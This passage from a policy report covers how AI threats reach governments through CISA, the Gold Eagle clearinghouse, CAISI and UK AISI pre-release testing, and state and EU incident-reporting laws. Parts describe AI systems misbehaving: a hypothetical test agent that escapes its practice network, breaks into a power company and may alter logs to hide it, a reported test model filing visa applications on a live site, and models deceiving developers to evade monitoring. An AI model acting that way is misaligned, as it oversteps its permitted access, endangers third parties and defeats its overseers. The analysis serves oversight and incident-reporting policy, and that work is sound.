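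1. **Submission.** The provider emails the collaborative or fills in an encrypted web form. It works through CISA's checklist, giving server addresses, times, the model involved, the industry under threat and what it has done in response. The checklist also asks how confident it is. The provider calls the activity suspicious, not confirmed, because the users might still be security testers. It marks the report TLP:AMBER.
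2. **Triage.** CISA's staff decide how urgent the report is. They would probably give it priority because the apparent targets supply electricity.
3. **Analysis.** Staff check the report and combine it with others. They might find that a security firm had reported one of the same server addresses a week earlier, which would make an attack more likely than a test.
4. **Enrichment.** Staff add context, such as similarities to a known group's methods. CISA also anonymizes what it receives, so the electricity companies need not learn which AI provider sent the warning.
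5. **Publication.** CISA sends out as much as the label allows. Here that might be a private alert to electricity companies with a list of addresses to block. It can also notify victims directly or coordinate action against the attackers' servers.

CISA can ask the provider follow-up questions at any stage. The 2015 information-sharing act protects the provider only for the parts of its report that meet the act's definitions of cyber threat information.

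Little public evidence shows how often AI companies have used this process, and CISA may now be less able to carry it out. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that President Trump had severely weakened the agency, ended an important mechanism for working with companies and frozen many partnerships with infrastructure operators. A company that sends a detailed report to an agency with too few analysts may get little back and decide not to report again.

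### How a software flaw moves through Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for flaws in ordinary software, which AI models can now find in large numbers. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury Department to form the clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Its job was to coordinate the search for flaws, check them and help distribute patches. The White House announced Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026, 12 days after the deadline.

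The administration has not named the participating companies, describing them only as "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies" (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported that Anthropic has said it will participate, and that an official said the company's Mythos model would help find flaws. At the launch, the administration also did not specify which agency would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

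Suppose a bank's engineers use an AI model to examine an open-source program and find a flaw that could expose customers' passwords. Public descriptions of Gold Eagle suggest the flaw would be handled as follows.

1. The bank submits the flaw to Gold Eagle.
2. Gold Eagle's software checks whether the flaw looks real and whether someone has already reported it. This screening matters because several organizations may use similar models to scan the same program.
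3. If the report meets CISA's requirements, it opens a case in VINCE, the platform CISA uses to coordinate the private disclosure of flaws, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled such disclosures for decades, can then take it on.
4. An analyst puts the bank in touch with the volunteers who maintain the program and asks them to confirm the flaw. A laboratory can assess the damage it might do if necessary. These are CISA's usual steps, as Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) outlines them.
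5. Engineers from government and industry decide how urgent the flaw is and help to fix it.
6. The maintainers release a patch, and the clearinghouse tells hospitals, utilities and other operators to install it.

The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritize vulnerabilities. It does not appear to have published an example of one that was later patched.

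The government could contribute most at the fifth step. It has information about foreign hackers' plans that software developers do not, and Cybersecurity Dive suggested that Gold Eagle could use it to decide which flaws need patches first. For instance, if an agency knew that a foreign group was preparing to attack water companies, officials could move a flaw in pump-control software up the list without sharing the classified reason with the developer.

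Security experts doubted that Gold Eagle could handle the volume of reports. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center did not have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers, who could break into one database instead of more than a thousand separate projects.

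Most flaws will go straight to the software's developers, and many will never reach Gold Eagle. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, said people would use Gold Eagle when a flaw needed national coordination, not as the first place to report it. Several industry groups have also started their own coordination projects, including Chainguard's Athena and the Linux Foundation's Akrites. Telling a company directly about a flaw in its product is usually quicker, but Gold Eagle has more to offer when the same flaw affects thousands of organizations that don't know they use the software.

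### The dispute over an AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) led by the Department of Homeland Security. ISACs already exist for industries such as finance, water and healthcare. The new one would share warnings about AI-related security threats across industries.

The AI-ISAC was still in development in February 2026. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that the plan was in a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were still deciding how government and industry would share its leadership and how to avoid duplicating private efforts. It appears not to have launched publicly by early October, so it has no members, reports or working route to the government.

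The IT-ISAC, which serves the information technology industry, thinks the government should drop the idea of a separate ISAC for AI. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools an attacker may use, and that nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or customized malware. Existing centers already discuss AI threats with their members and exchange warnings through a national council. They also have trusted ways to exchange sensitive information with the government, which could already use them to share what it knows about AI threats. The IT-ISAC has an interest in keeping this work, but Meserole also urged Congress to build on existing channels because that would be faster than creating new institutions.

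The main reply is that AI threats affect every industry. Once attackers have a working jailbreak, they can use the same model against a bank, a hospital and a water company on the same day. Each industry's ISAC might see only one attack, and the AI developer might be the only one who knows that all three came from the same accounts. An AI-ISAC could connect the developer to all the industries at once.

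This shows that AI developers and the existing centers need to be connected, but the national council might be able to connect them without a new center. Michael Daniel, a White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, told CyberScoop that phishing with AI tools may still be just phishing, or may be fundamentally different. The IT-ISAC's argument is strong for AI-assisted versions of familiar attacks but weaker for jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities, which AI developers understand better than banks or hospitals do.

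### Free-riding, late reports and threats outside cybersecurity

A company benefits from other companies' warnings even if it sends none. It may be tempted not to contribute, because its own reports take work, may help a rival and may embarrass it if they leak. The Forum limits this temptation by keeping the group small, since six companies can probably notice if one of them never contributes. But the Forum has not said publicly whether members must share a minimum amount.

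Small groups also leave companies out. Elon Musk's xAI was not among the six members that Meserole listed. If the Forum's members share a jailbreak and block it, attackers may try it on an outside developer that has not heard about it. The Forum said in February 2026 that it planned to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies.

Free-riding is easier at CISA and Gold Eagle, but it also does less harm there. A utility that installs a patch becomes safer even if it has never reported a flaw, and protecting such organizations is part of the purpose. The danger is that too few organizations will report flaws. The public cannot tell which AI companies are contributing to Gold Eagle because the administration keeps its participants secret.

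None of the three working channels appears to set companies a firm deadline. CISA asks for information "early and often", but its playbook imposes no requirements. Companies often have reasons to wait, since an early report may be wrong and an investigation may be unfinished. Delay is especially harmful when the report concerns a software flaw. In March 2026 the security firm Mandiant said that patches were arriving an average of seven days after attackers began to exploit the flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If a report of a flaw waits a month for an analyst, attackers could therefore do much of their damage before anyone at Gold Eagle reads it.

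A company can privately send other defenders details such as a few server addresses long before it is ready to publish a full report, which took Anthropic about two months in the GTG-1002 case. It may still decide not to share if it thinks a voluntary report could create legal duties, so the Forum wants voluntary sharing kept separate from compulsory reporting.

The largest gap is in sharing information about threats outside cybersecurity. In its playbook, CISA excludes risks to human life, health, property and the environment, and tells organizations to follow their own procedures for these. Gold Eagle handles software flaws, and the planned AI-ISAC would cover security threats to and from AI systems. A developer that finds a new way to get its model to give advice about dangerous pathogens can warn five competitors through the Forum, but it would have to rely on its own contacts at CAISI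 or another agency to warn the government.

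## Government testing of unreleased models

A company that reports voluntarily decides what the government hears. Officials can learn more by testing a model themselves before its release, if the company lets them. The United States does this through CAISI's agreements with five developers and through a newer process under Executive Order 14409, in which the NSA judges models' hacking ability against a secret standard. UK AISI does similar testing. Developers take part voluntarily in all three processes, and the US government has stopped publishing what its testers find.

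### What access to a model can mean

Officials with access to the model can choose their own tests and follow up on surprising results. If the developer reports that the model failed to break into a simulated power company, they can check whether the task was too hard for the model or whether the developer gave it poor tools and too little time.

The most limited kind of access is a query interface, through which testers send prompts to the company's servers and get roughly the answers customers will get. A model that refuses to write malicious code in these tests may still be able to write it, and an attacker may later find a jailbreak that gets past the refusal. The company can also read every prompt, so an agency cannot include classified information in its questions.

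Testers can measure abilities that a model's safeguards hide if the developer gives them a version with reduced safeguards. Comparing this version with the public one also shows how much protection the safeguards provide. Suppose the version with reduced safeguards completes 12 of 20 hacking tasks and the public version completes one. The danger then depends mainly on whether people can bypass the safeguards, so the testers should spend their remaining time trying to bypass them.

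Internal documents help testers interpret the scores. Training records can show whether the model had already seen the test questions, and logs can show how an AI agent reached its result. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave the example of an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a huge mistake along the way. Testers would miss the mistake if they looked only at the final result.

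Access to the weights allows the most thorough tests. An agency can run the model on its own computers with classified questions, train it further to bring out hidden abilities, and study its internal workings. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 privately because Z.ai had published the weights. The developer of a closed model takes a much bigger risk by handing over the weights, because each extra copy could be stolen. A developer can reduce this risk by installing the model in a classified government environment under agreed controls, as Anthropic and the NNSA did in 2024 for their tests for nuclear risks.

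### CAISI's agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The government was to receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

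Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI on May 5, 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, said CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST did not say whether any developer had shared its model weights. Amazon and Meta, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, were not among the five companies with agreements.

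By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The total also includes tests of released models, so it is a poor measure of how much testing happens before release. NIST did not give separate totals or say how often developers had changed a model because of CAISI's findings.

CAISI needs help from other agencies to judge unfamiliar threats. For instance, a software tester may not know whether a model's advice about growing a virus would work, but a government biologist might. CAISI therefore convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies. When the Commerce Department set it up in November 2024, its members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. Evaluators from across government can take part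 in CAISI's tests and give feedback through the taskforce.

The public now learns little about this work. In June 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop releasing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, citing national security, according to Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July, so the instruction may have applied only to American models at first. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported.

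CAISI is now officially named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered the executive branch in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The center still issues general guidance. On October 16 it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten practices for handling AI agents that take significant actions without instructions, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

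### How UK AISI differs

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) called the American center a "bit player" in current debates about AI and described its British counterpart as far larger and more powerful.

The British institute cannot legally require a developer to hand over a model, so it also relies on companies' cooperation. It has tested unreleased models since 2024, when it and its American counterpart jointly examined a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published the results.

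UK AISI belongs to Britain's science and technology department, not to an intelligence agency. But the British government strengthened the institute's links with the security agencies in February 2025, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The institute would also set up a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI.

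UK AISI has published research despite these links. Its July 2026 study of open-weight models set out its tasks, scores and limitations, so outside researchers can challenge its conclusions. Outsiders cannot tell from the study how much the institute withholds, because they would not know about tests it never mentioned.

British testers also depend on US government decisions. When the US restricted foreign access to Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, it shut out UK AISI, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. Allies kept access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version.

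### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the White House order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to create the second American process. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST, although CAISI already had agreements with the developers.

Under section 3(a), the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials before deciding which models pass the threshold on the classified benchmark. Section 3(a) does not require the director to consult CAISI. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would not pass the threshold.

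Under Section 3(b), the agencies must design a voluntary framework with developers. The first part of the framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. A developer could not work this out alone because the test and the passing score are classified.

The second part lets a developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These might be banks or power companies that use the model to find their own weaknesses before attackers can. If a developer planned to give a model to such partners on June 30 and sell it to everyone on July 31, the government could have access from May 31 at the earliest. It would normally finish its tests before the partners started work, a month before the public could buy the model.

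Thirty days is enough for a limited test, judging by the 22 days CAISI took to report on GLM-5.2 after its release. But it leaves little time for a developer to fix a serious problem and officials to retest the model. Since 30 days is a maximum, a developer could also give officials much less time.

The terms of access must protect confidentiality and intellectual property and address cybersecurity and insider risk, but the order leaves the details to the framework. A contract might specify which staff can use the model, where they can run it and when they must delete it. Developers would need such terms in a binding agreement, because under section 5(c) the order itself creates no rights enforceable against the government. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could become a target for attackers.

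The third part lets developers and officials choose the trusted partners together. Early access could be commercially valuable as well as useful for defense, since a bank on the list could fix its software before a rival saw the model. The order does not specify how a company qualifies.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. If the NSA found that a model could break into a power grid's controls, the agency could not use section 3 to stop the release. Officials could still ask the developer to wait, or they could look for authority in another law.

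### The unpublished framework

The administration met its deadline but did not publish the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that an official said on August 3 that it was complete, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details, so other developers, researchers and American allies would have to guess at them.

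Some of the framework's contents leaked. People briefed on the meetings said it covered only closed models that were among the most advanced and posed a risk to national security, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework did not clearly define how advanced a model had to be. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption for open models in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

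This exemption covers the models that are hardest to control after release. If an American company planned to publish the weights of a very capable hacking model, the reported framework would not let officials test it before release. They could download and test it afterward, when attackers could download it too. The exemption makes more sense if open models keep trailing closed ones, because the government may have tested a similar closed model months earlier.

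The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records but exempts some kinds of information. It sued four parts of the government on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case that the administration was choosing which companies could release products, without legal authority or oversight from Congress.

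The first part of that claim goes further than the public evidence. Section 3(c) denies officials a licensing power, and no one has published an example of the framework being used to block a release. But a company may not feel free to refuse a request from an administration that can hurt it in other ways. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the order requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a powerful model might affect companies' compliance with the framework.

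On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a blog post about the government's letter, listed what officials had withheld:

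- A seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government said was the record covering its legal authority.
- Twenty-eight emails and letters, 46 pages in all, naming trusted partners that officials had cleared for early access to a covered model.

The emails and letters are dated from June 25 to September 17, so officials seem to have started approving partners about five weeks before they finished the framework. These records are also a sign that the government has treated at least one model as covered.

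The government cited national security, among other reasons, for withholding the framework, and said it could not reasonably separate any part for release. The national security exemption protects only properly classified information. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) had noted in August that the order classified the benchmark and the threshold, not the framework. Officials may have classified the framework later, or it may contain classified details. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims, and the White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

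Congress may make more progress than the courts. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month and that incoming committee leaders promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry.

### The dispute over secret standards

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, urged the White House in a letter to release the framework. The group's Tim Harper told CBS News that the public had a right to know how the government interpreted the law (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026).

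The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned about errors. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. For example, the NSA might give a model poor tools, see it fail and wrongly conclude that it was safe. The Federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government officials would still make the final decision.

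This would allow outside checks without publishing the tests. But the Pentagon pays for several of these centers, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the centers would be less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of the developers. The review would also take up some of the 30 days. The Federation's other, simpler proposal is for NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organization does.

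The White House argues that some of the evaluation must stay secret because it may involve classified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* quoted a spokesperson who defended withholding unclassified material too: "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them". Semafor's columnist thought the real purpose of early access was to give the government a head start on new capabilities. If a model finds a security flaw in foreign computers, the NSA may want to exploit it before its targets fix it. Publishing the test could reveal what the agency was looking for.

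That is a good reason to hide the test questions and the flaws that a model finds. Publishing the questions would also let developers train on them. The first reason is weaker for the passing score, although thieves might use a published score to identify the models most worth stealing. It hardly applies to the rules on who can become a trusted partner, how long officials keep a model or what happens after a dangerous result. With PortBench, CAISI kept its questions private and still published its methods and scores. The administration could likewise publish the framework after removing any details that really are classified.

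### Senator Warner's account of the Mythos test

An NSA test of Anthropic's Mythos shows how hard it is for the public to judge a secret result. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described the test at a congressional hearing in June 2026. He said the NSA's director, Joshua Rudd, had told him that the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026).

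An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a more cautious account, saying that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The difference between the accounts matters because a program may contain a flaw that an attacker can use only after logging in, or that another defense blocks. Finding such a flaw is much easier than getting into the system and reading secret files.

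Anthropic and the intelligence agencies ran the test together through Project Glasswing, a restricted program for finding and fixing flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) stressed that it was an authorized exercise, not an outside attack. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so the testers probably gave Mythos access that a foreign hacker would first have to obtain.

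The accounts are good evidence that Mythos quickly found flaws in sensitive government systems, because both Warner and the unnamed official said so. They do not establish that it broke into almost all classified systems, because Warner was repeating what Rudd had told him and no agency had publicly confirmed the claim when IBTimes UK reported it. To judge that claim, the public would need to know how many systems the NSA tested, what access Mythos started with, how much people helped it and what Rudd counted as breaking in. The NSA could probably answer at least the last two questions without publishing a full list of the flaws, which would help attackers.

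### Limits on what testers can find

Voluntary testing works only while companies and officials cooperate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". But CBS News reported that companies do not have to say whether they took part, and that neither they nor the government must release the results. If another developer skipped the review, the public might never find out. The government can also lose access to a model. Reuters, citing the New York Times, reported that the NSA lost access to Mythos during the administration's dispute with Anthropic.

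CAISI also lacks staff and computing power. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, said that CAISI did not have the resources for rigorous testing that big technology companies have, as Gold reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. CAISI hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since filled in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead officials to soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think it could bring CAISI more influence and money.

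More computing power would help because testers need many attempts to rule out rare behavior. If a model behaves safely in all of n independent runs, the true rate of dangerous behavior could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 30 safe runs, the model might still do something dangerous one time in ten. Testers would need about 300 safe runs to lower that limit to 1%. That many runs take little computing power for short questions but a lot for an agent that works for hours on each task. Testers must also start again if the developer makes a major change to the model.

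The government may never test models that a company uses only internally. A developer could use a powerful model to write its own software or train its next model, with no plan to offer the model to anyone else. The 30-day window would then never open, because it depends on a planned release to trusted partners. Under Section 3, the developer may ask whether such a model is covered but does not have to. The model could still be stolen or act outside its instructions.

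The White House accord that six technology companies signed on September 29 fills some of this gap. It commits them to internal controls on models during training as well as after release. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord is voluntary too, and a company's own auditor cannot replace an agency that can test the model against classified threats.

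## Incident reports required by law

Testing before release depends on companies' consent and cannot reveal what goes wrong later. Some laws therefore require developers to report serious incidents. California's requirement has applied since January 2026, and New York's begins in January 2027. The European Union has one for the most capable general-purpose models, but the United States has no equivalent federal law. Even under the state laws, a developer may not have to report a stolen model or an agent that breaks into another company, because most of the reporting criteria require death, injury or enormous damage.

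### Who must report, and by when

The state incident-reporting duties come from California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU's AI Act imposes two incident-reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure, but the EU has postponed its high-risk rules until at least December 2027. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and requires reports "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for these reports.

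The last row of the table describes a rule that CISA proposed under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It would apply to organizations that suffer cyberattacks, whether or not the attackers used AI. The details may change in the final rule, which went to the White House budget office for review on October 1, 2026, according to Mondaq.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Who else may see the report |
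|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Legislature, governor, state agencies and federal government, if the state forwards it |
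| New York, RAISE Act | The same developers, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same four kinds | 72 hours from a finding or reasonable belief that an incident occurred; the same 24-hour rule | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority | Other government bodies, if the office forwards it |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authority | Other EU and national authorities, under confidentiality rules |
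| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Other EU and national authorities, under confidentiality rules |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | About 316,000 organizations in 16 critical sectors | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours from a ransom payment | CISA | Other federal agencies |

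California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of these:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The laws define this as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and only certain conduct by a model counts.
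- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell either state. Most misuse by people also falls outside the laws. A cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight or escaped someone's control. People made the important decisions in the GTG-1002 spying campaign, so the laws would probably not cover a similar campaign even if it did a billion dollars of damage. The EU Code is closer to what security agencies need because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, and gives developers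 five days to report them.

Both states require large developers to send a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries give officials some information about models that may never reach the federal government's 30-day testing window.

New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when a developer formally finds that an incident occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe one did, so the developer cannot gain time by delaying the finding. California's deadline runs from the discovery of the incident, but the law does not define discovery. In both states, a developer with poor monitoring can report long after an incident without missing the deadline.

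The fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. These are small sums for companies of this size, so the threat of bad publicity may matter more.

### How the laws protect companies' secrets

California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Both states let developers redact the safety frameworks and model reports they must publish, removing trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or the developer's own cybersecurity. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

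The incident reports may contain few secrets. The state forms cover the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. An intelligence analyst could not link such a report to a known hacking group without server addresses, prompts or logs. Reports under the EU Code cover the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025). Developers must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

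California's emergency office must also report anonymized totals to the legislature and governor each year. The first report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first report is due a year later. Because so few companies build frontier models, readers might guess which one was behind an incident, so officials may have to leave out the most useful details.

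Neither California nor New York has to send anything to a national security agency. California's officials may forward reports to the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's officials can choose whether to weigh those risks. This discretion is a weakness because a state official without a clearance may not realize that an odd incident matches something the NSA has been following. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a developer whose agent misbehaved in a classified test might have to withhold the details from the state.

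CIRCIA, passed in 2022, requires CISA to share incident reports with the relevant federal agencies within 24 hours. It also exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests and requires CISA to publish anonymized findings every quarter. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and national security interests, but it does not provide for automatic sharing with member states' intelligence services.

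### An agent that breaks out of a test

Suppose New York's law and CIRCIA's rule, as proposed, are both in force in March 2027. A large developer tells an unreleased agent to break into a practice network. On March 1 the agent finds an open internet connection, uses a leaked password to enter the system of a real company that runs power plants, and copies some files. Nobody is hurt and the power stays on. The developer notices odd traffic on March 11, confirms what happened on March 15 and phones the power company on March 16.

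- **California and New York** receive no report. There was no injury, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent did not deceive its developer.
- **The EU AI Office** might be owed a report by March 20, five days after the developer learned of its model's role, if the developer has signed the Code and the break-in counts as serious. The duty is doubtful if the victim is American and the developer has never offered the model in Europe. Article 73 would not apply, because the agent is not a high-risk system on the European market.
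- **CISA** should hear from the power company, not the developer. If the loss of files is serious enough and the power company recognizes this on March 16, its report is due on March 19.

If the agent also altered the developer's logs to hide what it had done, this could be a critical safety incident, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. The developer would still have to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it did, and engineers recognized this on March 15, New York's report would be due on March 18 and California's on March 30, 29 days after the break-in.

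The power company's reporting deadline depends on when the developer calls. If the developer didn't call and the agent left no obvious traces, the power company might never learn that it had something to report. None of the laws in the table requires the developer to call.

Voluntary federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), includes coordinating with affected parties among its ten practices. Parnes (2026), an executive at a security vendor, argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance still leaves victims dangerously exposed. Security vendors have an interest in that conclusion, but the invented case supports it, because its victim has to rely on the developer's goodwill.

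### The missing federal duty

The White House has demanded incident reports without creating a legal duty to make them. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had filed visa applications on a live government website, the president's AI task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, called reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quoted the task force's warning that “a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated”. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* noted that the government had not explained how it would check compliance or punish companies that failed to report.

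At its first meeting, on October 15, the task force agreed to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". It did not discuss new laws, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon technology official, was given the job of designing the process.

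The voluntary guidance came out the next day. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The invented break-in would qualify even if it had affected no outsiders. A jailbreak would not qualify, because a person directs it. The guidance asks developers to share details of control incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Any legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA still applies.

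CNA reported that Michael told the task force on November 12 about progress on national standards for developers' incident reports. Members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Shorouk News, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials at the meeting had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months. A month earlier, the task force had threatened unspecified consequences.

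Officials met AI companies again in early December, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, but the task force had apparently not published a reporting standard by then. On the technical side, NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide and may add a section on AI misuse and malfunctions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

The state laws could make a federal standard binding. California and New York can both let developers comply by following federal law or guidance that is at least roughly as strict as their own rules. A developer that chose this option and then ignored the guidance would break state law, even if the federal government considered the guidance voluntary. New York would still receive copies of the incident reports, but California might not.

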